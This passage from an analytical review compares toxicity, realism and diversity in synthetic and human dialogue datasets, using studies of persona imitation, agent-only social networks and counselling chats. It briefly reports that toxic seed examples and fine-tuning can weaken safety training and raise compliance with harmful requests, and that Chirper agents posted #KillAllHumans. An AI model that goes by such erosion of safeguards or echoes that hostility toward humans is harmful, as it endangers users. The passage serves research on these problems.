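If a model imitates a person accurately, its values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, because its replies would sometimes be as mild as the person's mildest tweets and sometimes as harsh as the harshest. For most models, the values were instead concentrated above 0.5. Google's models had a sharp peak at 1, so an unusually large number of their replies were at least as toxic as the most toxic of those 30 tweets.

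Nudo and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate a person's most noticeable traits. Their other results support this; for instance, Mistral's imitations used emojis and hashtags far more often than the real users did. For toxicity, though, the even spread is a slightly unfair standard, because people may well be ruder when they answer a political opponent than in their average tweet. If so, their real replies would also be concentrated above 0.5. Running the calculation on those replies would show how much of the pattern is exaggeration. The comparison with the 5% rate doesn't have this problem, because the people and the models were answering the same posts.

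This is the best evidence so far that toxic seeds can get past safety training, and it makes the unreported toxicity of the initial samples in Synthetic-Persona-Chat seem more important. It is less clear why GPT-5.2 resisted, because any of several differences could explain it. GPT-5.2 is a newer model from a different company, and the Reddit threads were about hobbies and relationships rather than an election. Its sample comments also illustrated a writing style, whereas the 30 tweets all came from the person the other model was supposed to be. Builders who want to use real messages as samples should test the model on them first.

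### A simulated forum more toxic than the original

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated a whole community, Voat's technology section v/technology, in 30 runs of 30 simulated days each. They compared the results with 30 separate months of the real forum.

About 610 agents took part in each run. They could share links from a list of those real users had once posted, write their own posts, comment, search, or only read. They had no memory, and an agent opening a thread saw at most three earlier items from it. A Dolphin version of Mistral 24B generated all the text. The researchers chose this uncensored model because safety-trained models tend to be polite and agree with each other, which would not suit a simulation of an argumentative forum.

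A classifier trained to detect hate speech, including the implicit kind, gave these average scores:

| | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Everything | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The simulation was more toxic overall than the real discussions, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Its opening posts scored almost four times as high for toxicity as the real ones, but its comments scored about 15% lower.

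A simulated month had 593 opening posts and 904 comments on average. If the opening posts had been as mild as the real ones, the average for the whole simulation would have been

(593 × 0.031 + 904 × 0.161) / (593 + 904) ≈ 0.109,

which is below the 0.119 of the real forum. The opening posts therefore account for the entire excess.

Tomašević and colleagues attribute this to the characters' settings, the prompts for opening posts, and the choice of links. The task may also have contributed, because agents wrote a commentary when they shared an article, while people on link-sharing forums often post just the headline. If Voat's users did so too, part of the difference comes from comparing headlines with opinions rather than humans with models.

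The mild comments are easier to explain, because quarrels build up over time and the agents had no memory of earlier exchanges. In the real forum, 8.7% of the pairs of users who interacted did so more than once in a month, compared with 5.9% in the simulation. Toxicity in the simulation also did not increase further down a thread, once the researchers allowed for the difference between opening posts and comments.

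### Toxicity as a setting

Each agent in the Voat simulation had an assigned level of toxicity: "absolutely no" for 80% of them, "no" for 15%, and "moderately" for 5%. The average toxicity of what the agents wrote rose with the assigned level in all 30 runs, so the setting worked. But it evidently wasn't the main source of toxicity, since the simulated forum was more toxic overall than the real one even though 95% of its members were supposed not to be toxic at all.

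The rest of the character is a plausible source. Each agent had an age, a level of education, a few interests, and one of four right-of-centre political outlooks, such as "Anti-Elite Populist Right". The researchers chose these outlooks to resemble Voat's users, but the proportions were their own estimate. In a separate set of 10-day simulations, they changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Effect on average toxicity |
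|---|---|
| Neutral characters | −46.7% |
| Characters without political views | −17.3% |
| Temperature of 0.3 instead of 0.6 | −0.3% |
| Temperature of 0.9 instead of 0.6 | +6.9% |

Only the effect of neutral characters was clearly distinguishable from chance. Political views alone explain at most part of it.

These percentages don't apply to the main 30-day simulation. Average toxicity in the 10-day version was 0.459 before any changes, more than three times the 0.143 in the 30-day version. With neutral characters it was still about 0.245, twice the level of the real forum. The test shows that characters strongly affect toxicity, as they did when Deshpande and colleagues gave ChatGPT personas, but not how much neutral characters would have changed the 30-day result.

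One possible reason why Synthetic-Persona-Chat is so polite is a low temperature, which makes unlikely words rarer. However, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 in the Voat simulation hardly changed the toxicity, which makes this explanation less convincing. The result might be different for small talk, because the Voat simulation used a model without safety training to play partisans, and insults may not be unlikely words for such a model.

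The simulation's text is more toxic than the human text, and unlike Grok-2's bullying chats, it has a large human sample to support the comparison. But its builders set out to produce toxicity. They did not run the same forum with a safety-trained model, although they propose this as a next step, so nobody knows how much of the 0.143 comes from the uncensored model and how much from the characters. They also had difficulty distributing the toxicity realistically between opening posts and replies. Adjusting the settings until the overall average matched the human one would still leave the opening posts too hostile and the replies too mild.

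### Networks where every user is an agent

The agents in these experiments followed researchers' instructions. Chirper, a social network resembling X, provides a longer record of agents interacting by themselves. Every user is a language model with a memory and, usually, a "backstory" describing its character. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed over 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents. The posts date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they show how models behaved then.

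They counted a post as toxic if Perspective gave it more than 0.5, and found that 31% of the agents had written at least one toxic post. This sounds like a lot, but the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If each post had the same probability *p* of being toxic, then

1 − (1 − *p*)²²⁰ = 0.31,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0017, or about one post in 600. The true rate must be higher, because some agents were much more toxic than others and would have used up many toxic posts without adding to the 31%. So the figure is compatible with anything from a very polite network to a fairly rude one.

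*Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an earlier study of Chirper, found that in the network's first months over 97% of the content scored below 0.5 and over 99% of the accounts had never posted anything toxic. The share of accounts that had ever been toxic may be so far below the 31% because an agent that has just joined has had far fewer chances to cross the threshold than one that has posted for a year. Counts of users who have "ever" been toxic are only comparable if the users have posted a similar number of times.

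Hashemi and Macy compared who follows whom among agents on Chirper and among people in two human networks. They used a coefficient that is 0 if toxic and non-toxic users mix at random and 1 if each group follows only its own members. It was 0.064 on Chirper and 0.125 and 0.150 in the human networks. When they counted only users with at least four toxic posts as toxic, it was 0.100 on Chirper and 0.200 to 0.228 in the human networks. Toxic agents therefore clustered less than toxic people did, so a dataset of agents' conversations may contain fewer exchanges in which hostile users encourage each other.

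"Humans" were a prominent topic among the toxic posts, with #KillAllHumans as the main hashtag. Only 91 of the 32,000 agents took part in that hashtag, compared with 1,833 in #AIRights. Posts about humans in general were a little angrier than the average post, but also more optimistic.

The researchers also asked 500 agents whether they would share one of their own toxic posts again. Half first had to consider what harm the post might do, and these agents were 43% less willing to share it. The agents' answers may not match their behaviour. Still, the result suggests that a model can identify problems in its own writing when prompted. Jandaghi and colleagues relied on this ability when they used one model as both generator and critic.

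### Two pictures of Moltbook

Moltbook is a newer network for AI agents, and researchers disagree about how toxic it is. Chakraborty and colleagues collected 12,701 comments from 485 threads on the same four subjects as their Reddit threads. The average toxicity was 0.013, about an eighth of the human level on Reddit and less than half the level of GPT-5.2 with personas. The agents on Moltbook run on several different models, so the politeness of AI discussion isn't limited to GPT-5.2. But the threads don't match the Reddit ones, and the agents often talked about AI, which gives them less reason to insult each other than a subject like a disputed referee's decision.

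By contrast, *Form Without Function* (2026) classifies 27.6% of the posts and comments on Moltbook as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a total of 688,418. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. A polite but fraudulent investment tip, for example, would count as malicious but have a low toxicity score. Economics had the highest share of malicious content, at 48.46%. Politics, which was not one of the four subjects that Chakraborty and colleagues studied, had the highest share of toxic content, at 35.61%.

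Ten accounts wrote 20.5% of all the toxic, manipulative and malicious content, and a sample of a few hundred threads could easily miss most of what they wrote.

Toxic comments on Moltbook often appeared under harmless posts, and only 29.8% of them matched the toxicity of the post they answered. This suggests that certain agents are toxic wherever they comment, rather than that rude posts provoke rude replies. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, found a similar pattern in sentiment. In 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments, negative posts attracted the most replies, but the replies were usually neutral. Negative sentiment isn't the same as toxicity, since a sad post can be polite. Even so, a tendency for agents to calm the discussions they join would explain why simulated threads don't escalate. Coppolillo,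 Luceri and Ferrara (2026), in *Harm in AI-Driven Societies*, note that researchers know little about how harmful content affects the agents that read it.

### People talking to chatbots

Logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain conversations between people and models. Researchers can run a toxicity classifier on these logs and compare the share of user messages it flags with the share of model messages it flags.

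The comparison is hard to interpret because users make requests and the model responds to them. If someone demands a racist joke and the model refuses, the classifier should flag only the user's message. It should flag only the model's reply when someone politely asks for a scene in which two sailors insult each other and the model writes it. A model could therefore have more flagged messages than its users even if it was never ruder than they wanted. Counting the model's flagged replies separately for harmless and toxic requests would help, but polite requests for toxic text would still need their own category.

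The users in these logs are not a good human baseline for dialogue either, because they are giving instructions to a machine, and some are testing what they can get it to write. About a third of the conversations originally collected for WildChat-4.8M were judged toxic, a higher share than most people would expect between friends or colleagues. The logs mainly show how people treat chatbots, which makes them a poor guide for generating realistic small talk.

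### Which humans to compare with

The choice of human baseline can change the conclusion even if the synthetic data stays the same. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, a classifier flagged 3.9% of the crowdworkers' replies in ConvAI2 and 16.5% of human replies on Reddit. If it flagged 4% of a model's replies, the model would seem about as toxic as the crowdworkers but only about a quarter as toxic as the Reddit users.

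Pay and instructions encourage crowdworkers to be civil, but people on a political forum choose their own subjects, often use pseudonyms, and may have come to argue. This makes the result for Synthetic-Persona-Chat more impressive in one way, because its dialogue was more polite than that of people who already had reasons to be civil. But it also means that the drop from 53 strongly toxic conversations to 3 understates how much such dialogue differs from ordinary online discussion.

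On Voat, real comments scored six times as high for toxicity as real opening posts, so the human baseline depends on the type of message. A synthetic message with a score of 0.1 would be more toxic than a typical opening post there but less toxic than a typical comment. Tomašević and colleagues noticed the problem with their synthetic opening posts only because they scored them separately. Most comparisons of synthetic and human dialogue report a single figure for each and could miss such a problem.

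People in a forum dataset are also not typical of the forum's readers. Nudo and colleagues included only users with at least 50 tweets about the election, and Pagan and colleagues chose X users with at least 20 replies in their test data. These minimums make it possible to learn a person's style, but they select people who argue about politics a lot. If such people are ruder than average, a model that matched them would be ruder than the public.

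Moderation has the opposite effect, so the true gap between what people write and what GPT-5.2 writes is probably larger than 0.08. Chakraborty and colleagues downloaded their Reddit threads long after people had written them, by which time moderators would have removed some of the worst comments. No moderators removed any of GPT-5.2's comments.

The right baseline depends on what the data is for. A company that wants a friendly assistant can sensibly use crowdsourced chat and has no reason to match r/politics. A platform training a classifier to find abuse needs synthetic messages that resemble its own users' messages before moderation, which only the platform may have. Synthetic data that perfectly matched Persona-Chat would give the classifier almost no abuse to learn from.

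## Whether cleaner dialogue is less realistic or less diverse

Whatever keeps insults out of synthetic dialogue might also keep out slang, jokes, disagreement and odd turns of phrase. Human raters score synthetic dialogue at least as high as crowdsourced dialogue. Measures of topics and predictability show clearer losses, and some models trained on synthetic text perform worse than those trained on human text. However, none of these studies removed toxicity from ordinary dialogue while keeping everything else the same. Crowdsourced small talk also contains so little toxicity that removing the toxic parts could hardly cause losses this large.

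### Whether people can tell the difference

Jandaghi and colleagues took 200 pairs of characters from Persona-Chat and showed raters two conversations for each pair, one human and one synthetic. The raters had to say whether an AI had written the first, the second, both or neither. Three people judged each pair of conversations, and the majority decided:

| Generation round | Synthetic one picked as artificial | Human one picked as artificial | Tie | Agreement (kappa) | Raters |
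|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.2% | 30.1% | 52.7% | 0.41 | 50 |
| Two | 18.5% | 49.0% | 32.5% | 0.48 | 40 |
| Three | 8.8% | 35.2% | 56.0% | 0.22 | 11 |
| Three, new characters | 8.0% | 32.7% | 59.3% | 0.56 | 24 |

Jandaghi and colleagues conclude that 91% of the final conversations seem as human as the real ones. That figure includes ties, which presumably cover pairs where raters judged both conversations to be machine-generated, as well as pairs where they judged neither to be.

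In all three rounds, raters usually mistook the human conversation for the synthetic one. Excluding ties, they correctly identified the synthetic conversation in 36%, 27% and 20% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Since they did so much worse than chance, they must have noticed a real difference and misread it. They probably expected a machine to write clumsily, and so mistook the crowdworkers' clumsier conversations for synthetic ones.

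The paper's illustration of the task fits this explanation. In one conversation, a medical student and an islander compliment each other until the end. In the other, presumably the human one, somebody writes "bots" instead of "boats", corrects it in the next message, and says "it sucks" about the student's course. Jandaghi and colleagues also report that crowdworkers tended to copy words from their personas. Real people getting to know each other have no reason to do this, so Persona-Chat is a rather low standard for realism.

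The improvement in round three is doubtful. The raters' kappa was 0.22, which is low on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Eleven people made all 600 judgements, about 55 each, so the habits of one or two could have changed the result. The share of ties also rose by about 23 percentage points between rounds two and three, perhaps only because this smaller group was more willing to answer "both" or "neither".

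In a similar comparison, Kim and colleagues took 300 dialogues each from SODA, DailyDialog and BlendedSkillTalk and asked crowdworkers to compare them in pairs on six criteria. The crowdworkers preferred SODA to DailyDialog on all six and to BlendedSkillTalk on five, with no clear difference in how much each message depended on earlier ones. Kim and colleagues were surprised that SODA won on natural flow, but they also describe the two human-written datasets as artificial. People wrote those dialogues for researchers or learners, so they don't show how friends ordinarily talk.

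Judges also found replies from COSMO, a chatbot trained on SODA, more natural than the original human-written replies in DailyDialog 57% of the time. On conversations from SODA, they found COSMO's replies more natural 61% of the time than those of ChatGPT's December 2022 version, although ChatGPT's were more specific. Kim and colleagues suspect that training ChatGPT to be helpful and informative made it worse at chatting. If so, training a model for one kind of good behaviour can make its dialogue less realistic even when toxicity is not involved.

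Human judges matter in these tests because language models favour machine-written text. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) had two Llama models choose the better of two summaries. On a scale from −1 (always choosing human summaries) to 1 (always choosing machine-written ones), the models scored 0.56 and 0.62. The automated graders that rated Synthetic-Persona-Chat far above Persona-Chat may well have had the same bias.

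Even human ratings are imprecise. Experts found the bullying chats by Kazemi and colleagues about equally realistic, although the chats differed greatly in toxicity. Raters who see one or two conversations at a time also can't notice when many others in the dataset are nearly the same.

### Vocabulary

Kim and colleagues measured vocabulary with MTLD, the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity. It goes through a text word by word and tracks the number of distinct words as a share of all the words so far. "The dog saw the cat" has five words, four of them distinct, so the share is 0.8. Each time the share falls to a fixed limit, usually 0.72, the count starts again. The score is the average number of words between restarts, so a higher score means less repetition.

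SODA scored 68.0, modestly higher than four human-written datasets, which scored between 60.3 and 64.2. A fifth, Persona-Chat, scored much lower, at 43.6, probably because its workers had only a few persona sentences to talk about.

The seeds could explain that lead. Kim and colleagues had the same model write 100 conversations without a seed story, asking only for a long, in-depth conversation between two people. These scored 63.1, about the same as the better human datasets. Judges also found them less specific and less interesting than SODA's, although not clearly less natural.

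The emotions in SODA were also varied. According to an emotion classifier, the two most common emotions accounted for 24% of its messages, compared with 31% in BlendedSkillTalk and 39% in DailyDialog. The SODA sample came from conversations whose seeds named an emotion, which probably increased the variety.

MTLD has two weaknesses as a measure of what synthetic dialogue loses. Kim and colleagues calculated it for each conversation and averaged the scores, so the average doesn't reflect repetition between conversations. If a model wrote the same varied conversation a million times, the score would not fall. MTLD also doesn't measure realism. People repeat themselves a lot in casual conversation, so a very high score could be a sign of artificial dialogue.

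Builders of large datasets worry about repetition between conversations. *ConvoGen* (2025), which generates conversations between several agents, proposes a sampling method to avoid "repetitive, templated conversations" at scale. Assigning different personas may not be enough to prevent repetition. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that questions and instructions a model wrote in the role of many different personas were less diverse on every measure than human-written ones. These were single requests, not dialogues, but most dialogue builders use the same method of assigning each text a persona.

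### Topics and predictability

Synthetic-Persona-Chat covers fewer topics than Persona-Chat, even for similar characters. Jandaghi and colleagues used an algorithm that sorts conversations into a tree of topics, from general ones at level one to more specific ones further down:

| Level | Persona-Chat | Synthetic-Persona-Chat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | none |
| 2 | 232 | 213 | −8% |
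| 3 | 470 | 403 | −14% |
| 4 | 137 | 118 | −14% |
| 5 | 30 | 26 | −13% |

The synthetic dialogue has as many broad subjects as the human-written dialogue but 12% fewer topics overall. Jandaghi and colleagues call this slightly lower diversity, which seems fair. Algorithms that build topic trees usually give somewhat different trees each time, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the difference may partly be chance. But the synthetic dialogue has fewer topics at every level below the first, even though its conversations are longer and so had more room for different subjects.

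A much larger difference appears in how easy the conversations are to predict. The usual measure is perplexity. A model reads a text and gives a probability *p*(*wᵢ*) to each word that actually comes next, and over *N* words the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*wᵢ*)).

If the model gives every correct word a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5, as if it were choosing at random among five words each time. Text that the model predicts poorly has a high perplexity.

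Jandaghi and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each dataset and tested it on unseen conversations from that dataset. The perplexity was 122.5 for Persona-Chat and 5.24 for Synthetic-Persona-Chat. Elsewhere, the paper gives 65.6 and 5.5 for what seems to be the same test. Perplexity was therefore about 12 to 23 times as high on the human conversations as on the synthetic ones.

In a related test, a model had to pick the real next message from a list. It was right 64% of the time on the synthetic data and 14% on the human data. Jandaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that the synthetic conversations are more coherent. They may be right, since a reply that answers a question about pets is easier to predict than a sudden remark about football.

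But monotonous conversations are easy to predict too. In the paper's sample conversation, the speakers exchange lists of favourite bands. One replies, "Those are all great bands! I love them too," and three messages later the other replies, "Those are all great bands too! I love them too." Anyone who has read a few such conversations could guess most of the next one.

Calculating the perplexity of each message twice, with and without the conversation so far, could distinguish these explanations. Coherence makes a message easier to predict only if the model is given the earlier messages, whereas a stock phrase is easy to predict even without them. If synthetic messages are much easier to predict than human ones even on their own, they are uniform. Jandaghi and colleagues don't report this test.

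Their other results do point towards uniformity. The model trained on synthetic conversations had a perplexity of 1,032 on human conversations, more than eight times that of the model trained on human conversations. Perplexity normally rises somewhat when the training and test data come from different sources, but the increase should have been smaller if the synthetic conversations were just more coherent versions of the human ones.

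The later rounds may have made this worse. A model trained only on round one had a perplexity of about 203 on the human conversations, a fifth of the later figure. When Jandaghi and colleagues generated round one without the quality experts, the perplexity was 174. Selecting conversations for depth, coherence and likability may have moved the dataset away from human dialogue, and repeating the process may have moved it further. Toxicity can't explain the increase after round one, because it had almost disappeared by then. But each figure seems to come from a single training run, so unstable training could also have caused the jump.

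Jandaghi and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it can't generate realistic low-quality conversations. Both speakers are always fluent, the conversation always flows, and nobody interrupts or loses the connection. Humour was also hard to include. Some of this is deliberate, since a critic that favours good conversations filters out the stumbling ones.

### What readers notice in imitations of Reddit

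Real forum discussion is a harder standard than crowdsourced chat. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people a Reddit post followed by two discussions side by side, one real and one generated by GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. The discussions had the same structure and user names, and their comments were about the same length. The 203 participants whose answers counted made 1,205 judgements and picked the human discussion 61% of the time, only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. The BERT classifiers that Pagan and colleagues trained on single replies from other models were more accurate than these readers.

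People found it harder to tell Llama's discussions from human ones, identifying the human discussion 56% of the time against Llama and 66% against GPT-4o. In the bullying chats, a later Llama model also came closer to the human level of toxicity than GPT-4o did. Bouleimen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI optimised GPT-4o for reliability and safety as a commercial chatbot, while Llama's training data probably included more social media, but this is a guess because they didn't measure toxicity.

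Afterwards, the participants described in their own words how they had recognised the AI. The researchers analysed the answers of 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time. These are some of the clues and the share of answers that mentioned them:

| Clue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Too formal, polished or robotic | 49.1% |
| Few typos or little slang | 21.1% |
| No personality, or too much agreement | 19.3% |
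| Too much explanation | 15.8% |
| Too polite | 14.0% |
| No profanity or other emotional language | 12.3% |
| No sarcasm, irony or humour | 12.3% |

Readers noticed the missing profanity, but only about one in eight mentioned it or other emotional language, and four times as many mentioned formality. Adding swear words to such a discussion would therefore probably not make it pass for human, since it might still sound too formal.

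These 58 people may not have been especially good at the task. Each person judged about six pairs, so being right 80% of the time meant getting at least five. If everybody had the same 61% chance on each pair, the probability of that would be

6 × 0.61⁵ × 0.39 + 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.25,

or about 51 of the 203 participants. Most of the "experts" could have been ordinary participants with some luck. What they noticed is still interesting, but it isn't strong evidence of which clues work.

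### Counselling conversations

In counselling, a dialogue can be polite on both sides and still be unrealistic. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten datasets of emotional support dialogue. The human baseline was ESConv, a set of 1,300 chats between people with a problem and trained peer supporters. Two datasets were partly human, and the rest were synthetic. A language model labelled the emotion in each message and the supporter's strategy, such as asking a question or making a suggestion.

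In ESConv, 95% of the conversations began with negative feelings and 67% ended with positive ones. Some synthetic datasets were too optimistic, with 84% and 88% of conversations ending positively. But synthetic dialogue isn't always too cheerful. In one of the study's own datasets, only 7% of conversations ended positively, and more than half stayed negative, neutral or positive throughout.

Gong and colleagues also report that synthetic patients expressed a narrower range of emotions, concentrated on self-doubt, fear and anxiety. Their figures are stronger evidence of a different mix of emotions than of a narrower range. The five most common emotions made up 48% of patients' messages in the real data and 46% in the synthetic data, and the real patients were more often neutral or grateful.

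The supporters' behaviour was clearly narrower in some of the datasets. No strategy accounted for more than 24% of supporters' messages in ESConv, whereas questions and suggestions together made up 94% in PsychEval, a synthetic dataset. Real supporters talked about their own experience in 12% of messages, while those in the four existing synthetic datasets did so in at most 0.1%. But ESConv's supporters were peers, and professional counsellors say much less about themselves. In the two partly human datasets, supporters talked about their own experience in only 1.2% of messages.

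The most consistent difference was in how the speakers responded to each other. Let *x* be the supporter's strategy, *y* the patient's level of distress before the supporter's message, and *y′* the level afterwards. The researchers calculated

Σ *p*(*x*, *y*, *y′*) log₂ [*p*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*y′* | *y*)],

which measures how much the strategy reveals about the patient's next state that the current state doesn't already reveal. If patients recover on schedule whatever the supporter does, the result is zero. To allow for schedules that both speakers follow, Gong and colleagues subtracted the value they got after shuffling the supporters' messages within each stage of the conversation.

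The result was 0.039 bits for ESConv and 0.007 for conversations by GPT-4o, where the maximum would be about 1.6. So even real supporters evidently had little measurable effect from one message to the next, but the synthetic patients seemed to respond even less to what was said to them. When the same calculation used the supporter's emotion instead of the strategy, all eight synthetic datasets scored significantly below ESConv.

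Changing the prompt corrected only some of this. Gong and colleagues generated 100 conversations with their original prompt and 100 with added instructions for each property they wanted to improve. With the added instructions, patients began to recover 38% of the way through the conversation instead of 26%, closer to the 56% in ESConv. The link between strategy and distress rose only to 0.013 bits. Three newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did no better, and each closed less than 15% of the gap on the measures of how speakers respond to each other.

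ESConv is a single dataset, so some of its features may be unique to it. The other nine datasets, including one in which people acted out both parts, all had less varied patterns of distress. The study didn't measure toxicity, but it does show that synthetic dialogue can lose something important about human conversation in a setting where rudeness is not the main concern.

### Models trained on synthetic text

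Kazemi and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on whether synthetic data is as good as real data for training. The answer probably depends on the task, and rude text seems to be a hard case. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic sentences politely. One model learned from toxic sentences written by people, and ten others learned from synthetic ones. They tested all the models on human-written sentences, using a score that combines politeness, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning.

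The model trained on human sentences scored 0.481. Five models trained on toxic versions of neutral sentences from the same collection, ParaDetox, scored 0.428 to 0.459, or 5% to 11% lower. The other five, trained on toxic versions of negative film reviews, scored 0.322 to 0.362, or 25% to 33% lower. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 30%, therefore applies only to the models trained on film reviews.

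Pletenev and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the synthetic data. The human sentences contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets contained between 293 and 386. One generator, Qwen3-32B, used its most common swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times. A model trained on thousands of examples of one insult may fail to remove a rarer one. The human-trained model left 34 different insults in the test sentences after rewriting, and the models trained on synthetic data left between 36 and 49.

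This explanation fits the large drops less well than the small ones, but the evidence is weak even for the small ones. The film-review sets had more varied insults on average than the ParaDetox sets, yet the models trained on them did far worse. One film-review set had 386 different insults, almost as many as the human data, and its model scored only 0.338. The largest loss was in faithfulness to the original meaning, so the film reviews were probably a poor starting point. Among the five ParaDetox sets, the number of different insults was not clearly related to the score. The model trained on human data also had an advantage because its training and test sentences came from the same collection.

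The generators' refusals can't explain the gap, because Pletenev and colleagues used versions that would not refuse. A model that doesn't refuse to write abuse can still write it with less variety than people do.

Synthetic abusive dialogues can also be useful as training data. Lyu and colleagues trained a detector on their synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, then on 500 human-written examples of manipulation. It did as well on other human-written examples as a detector trained only on human-written ones, and much better on the synthetic dialogues. Models trained on the synthetic dialogues could predict, somewhat better than chance, which real discussions on Wikipedia and Reddit would turn into personal attacks. Given one discussion that did and one that did not, the best model would rank them correctly 64% of the time.

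Schaffelder and Gatt studied the effect of synthetic training data on ordinary answers. They had language models write new answers to the questions and tasks in Dolly, the dataset that undid much of the safety training in the experiment by Hawkins and colleagues. The human answers were about a third as long as the models' but more varied in their words, and their vocabulary grew faster as more text was added. They were only slightly more varied in meaning.

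The researchers then trained two Llama models on answers by people, by one model or by several models. To see how varied the trained models' own answers had become, they measured how perplexing the original Llama models found them:

| Training answers written by | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no further training) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| One model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Several models | 1.38 | 1.26 |
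| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

The synthetic answers in this table came from models in the same size class as the one being trained. Schaffelder and Gatt recommend using several models, since this prevented the narrowing they saw with one. This is an easy precaution, but for the 8B model it closed less than a tenth of the gap between the single-model result and the human one. Mistakes also raise perplexity, so a higher score is not always better.

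The researchers also tested the models' safeguards with harmful requests. Training on either human or synthetic answers made the models more likely to comply, so clean training data doesn't guarantee a safe model. The models trained on human answers tended to give poor answers to these requests, while those trained on synthetic answers gave better ones, which could make them more dangerous. Using several source models seemed safer when those models were small but riskier when they were large.

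### Whether removing toxicity causes the losses

The losses appear in the same datasets that contain little toxicity, but the filters may not have caused them, because human and synthetic dialogue differ in many other ways. In SODA, adding a story to the prompt raised the vocabulary score with the same model. In the counselling study, the choice of model affected the patients' distress most, and the prompt also had some effect. Jandaghi and colleagues tested removing their quality and faithfulness experts separately, but did not test removing the toxicity expert.

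Lyu and colleagues came closest to changing toxicity alone. When they switched off the step that made the abusers' messages harsher, language models rated the dialogues about as highly as before. But a difference would have been hard to detect, because the judges gave a 4 or a 5 out of 5 in 89% of cases across all the systems in the study's main comparison. Lyu and colleagues also didn't report whether the step changed the variety of the dialogues.

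Filtering doesn't have to reduce diversity. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) describes a filter for formulaic five-word phrases in synthetic conversations between users and an assistant. After filtering, a larger share of five-word sequences were unique. This result is almost guaranteed because the filter targets repetition, but it shows that the effect on diversity depends on what a filter removes. Outside dialogue, *No Safe Dose* (2026) varied the share of unsafe pictures in the training data of image generators and found no systematic loss of quality from removing them.

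For Synthetic-Persona-Chat, a rough calculation shows how little the deletion of toxic messages could have done. Perplexity averages over words on a logarithmic scale. If a share *f* of the text is rude, then

ln *P* = (1 − *f*) ln *P*_clean + *f* ln *P*_rude,

where *P* is the perplexity of the whole text and the other two are those of its clean and rude parts. About 3.5% of Persona-Chat's messages reach the medium toxicity band, by the estimate given earlier. Suppose these are wildly unpredictable, with a perplexity of 10,000. Deleting them all would lower the perplexity of Persona-Chat from 122.5 to about 104, nowhere near 5. To get there, the rude messages would need a perplexity with 40 digits.

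Deleting strongly toxic conversations would also not fully account for the difference in topics. Persona-Chat's synthetic counterpart had 67 fewer topics at level three, but Persona-Chat had only 53 strongly toxic conversations. Even if each of those had been the only conversation on its topic, deleting them all would have removed only 53 topics.

This calculation covers only deletion. Safety training can also change messages that would never have been rude, and it might make every speaker a little more agreeable and more like the others. Pagan and colleagues found that models without instruction training were harder to tell from people, which is compatible with this. But instruction training also teaches a model to be helpful, tidy and thorough, and any of these could make small talk sound artificial.

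The experiment proposed earlier, with two versions of a model that differ only in safety training, could settle this with little extra work. The researcher would already have the raw conversations from both versions and would only need to count their topics, measure their vocabulary and perplexity, and show some of them to raters. To test an added filter, the researcher would compare the filtered dataset with a copy of the original from which the same number of conversations had been deleted at random, because deleting any conversations usually reduces the number of topics.

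## How far the toxicity scores can be trusted

Most of the comparisons above rely on automatic toxicity scores, and the tools that produce them make systematic mistakes. A tool that makes the same mistakes on human and synthetic text will usually understate the difference between them. A tool can create a false difference only if its mistakes depend on whether a human or a model wrote the text, and there is some evidence that they do. Synthetic small talk is probably less toxic than human small talk, but a ratio such as 53 to 1 depends heavily on the tool, the threshold and the unit scored.

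### How the tools work

Perspective was trained on online comments that people had labelled. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that the labels didn't match the published definition of toxicity. The definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away, but labellers could call a comment toxic if it met either condition. A slightly rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic.

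The scores are easy to misread as the share of people who would find a comment toxic. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective had rated it 90% likely to be. Yet one user in a GitHub discussion quotes an explanation that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

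Part of the reason may be how Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, scaled the scores. Hartmann and colleagues explain that it used a set in which half the comments were toxic, and real dialogue contains far fewer. Suppose a score *p* is the correct probability for that balanced set, and the real share of toxic messages is π. The odds that a message with this score is toxic are then

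*p*/(1 − *p*) × π/(1 − π).

If 1% of messages in a dataset are toxic, a message that scores 0.8 has odds of 4 × 1/99 of being toxic, or a probability of about 4%. In very polite data, many messages just above a high threshold may therefore be false alarms. This would fit the mild examples from Persona-Chat.

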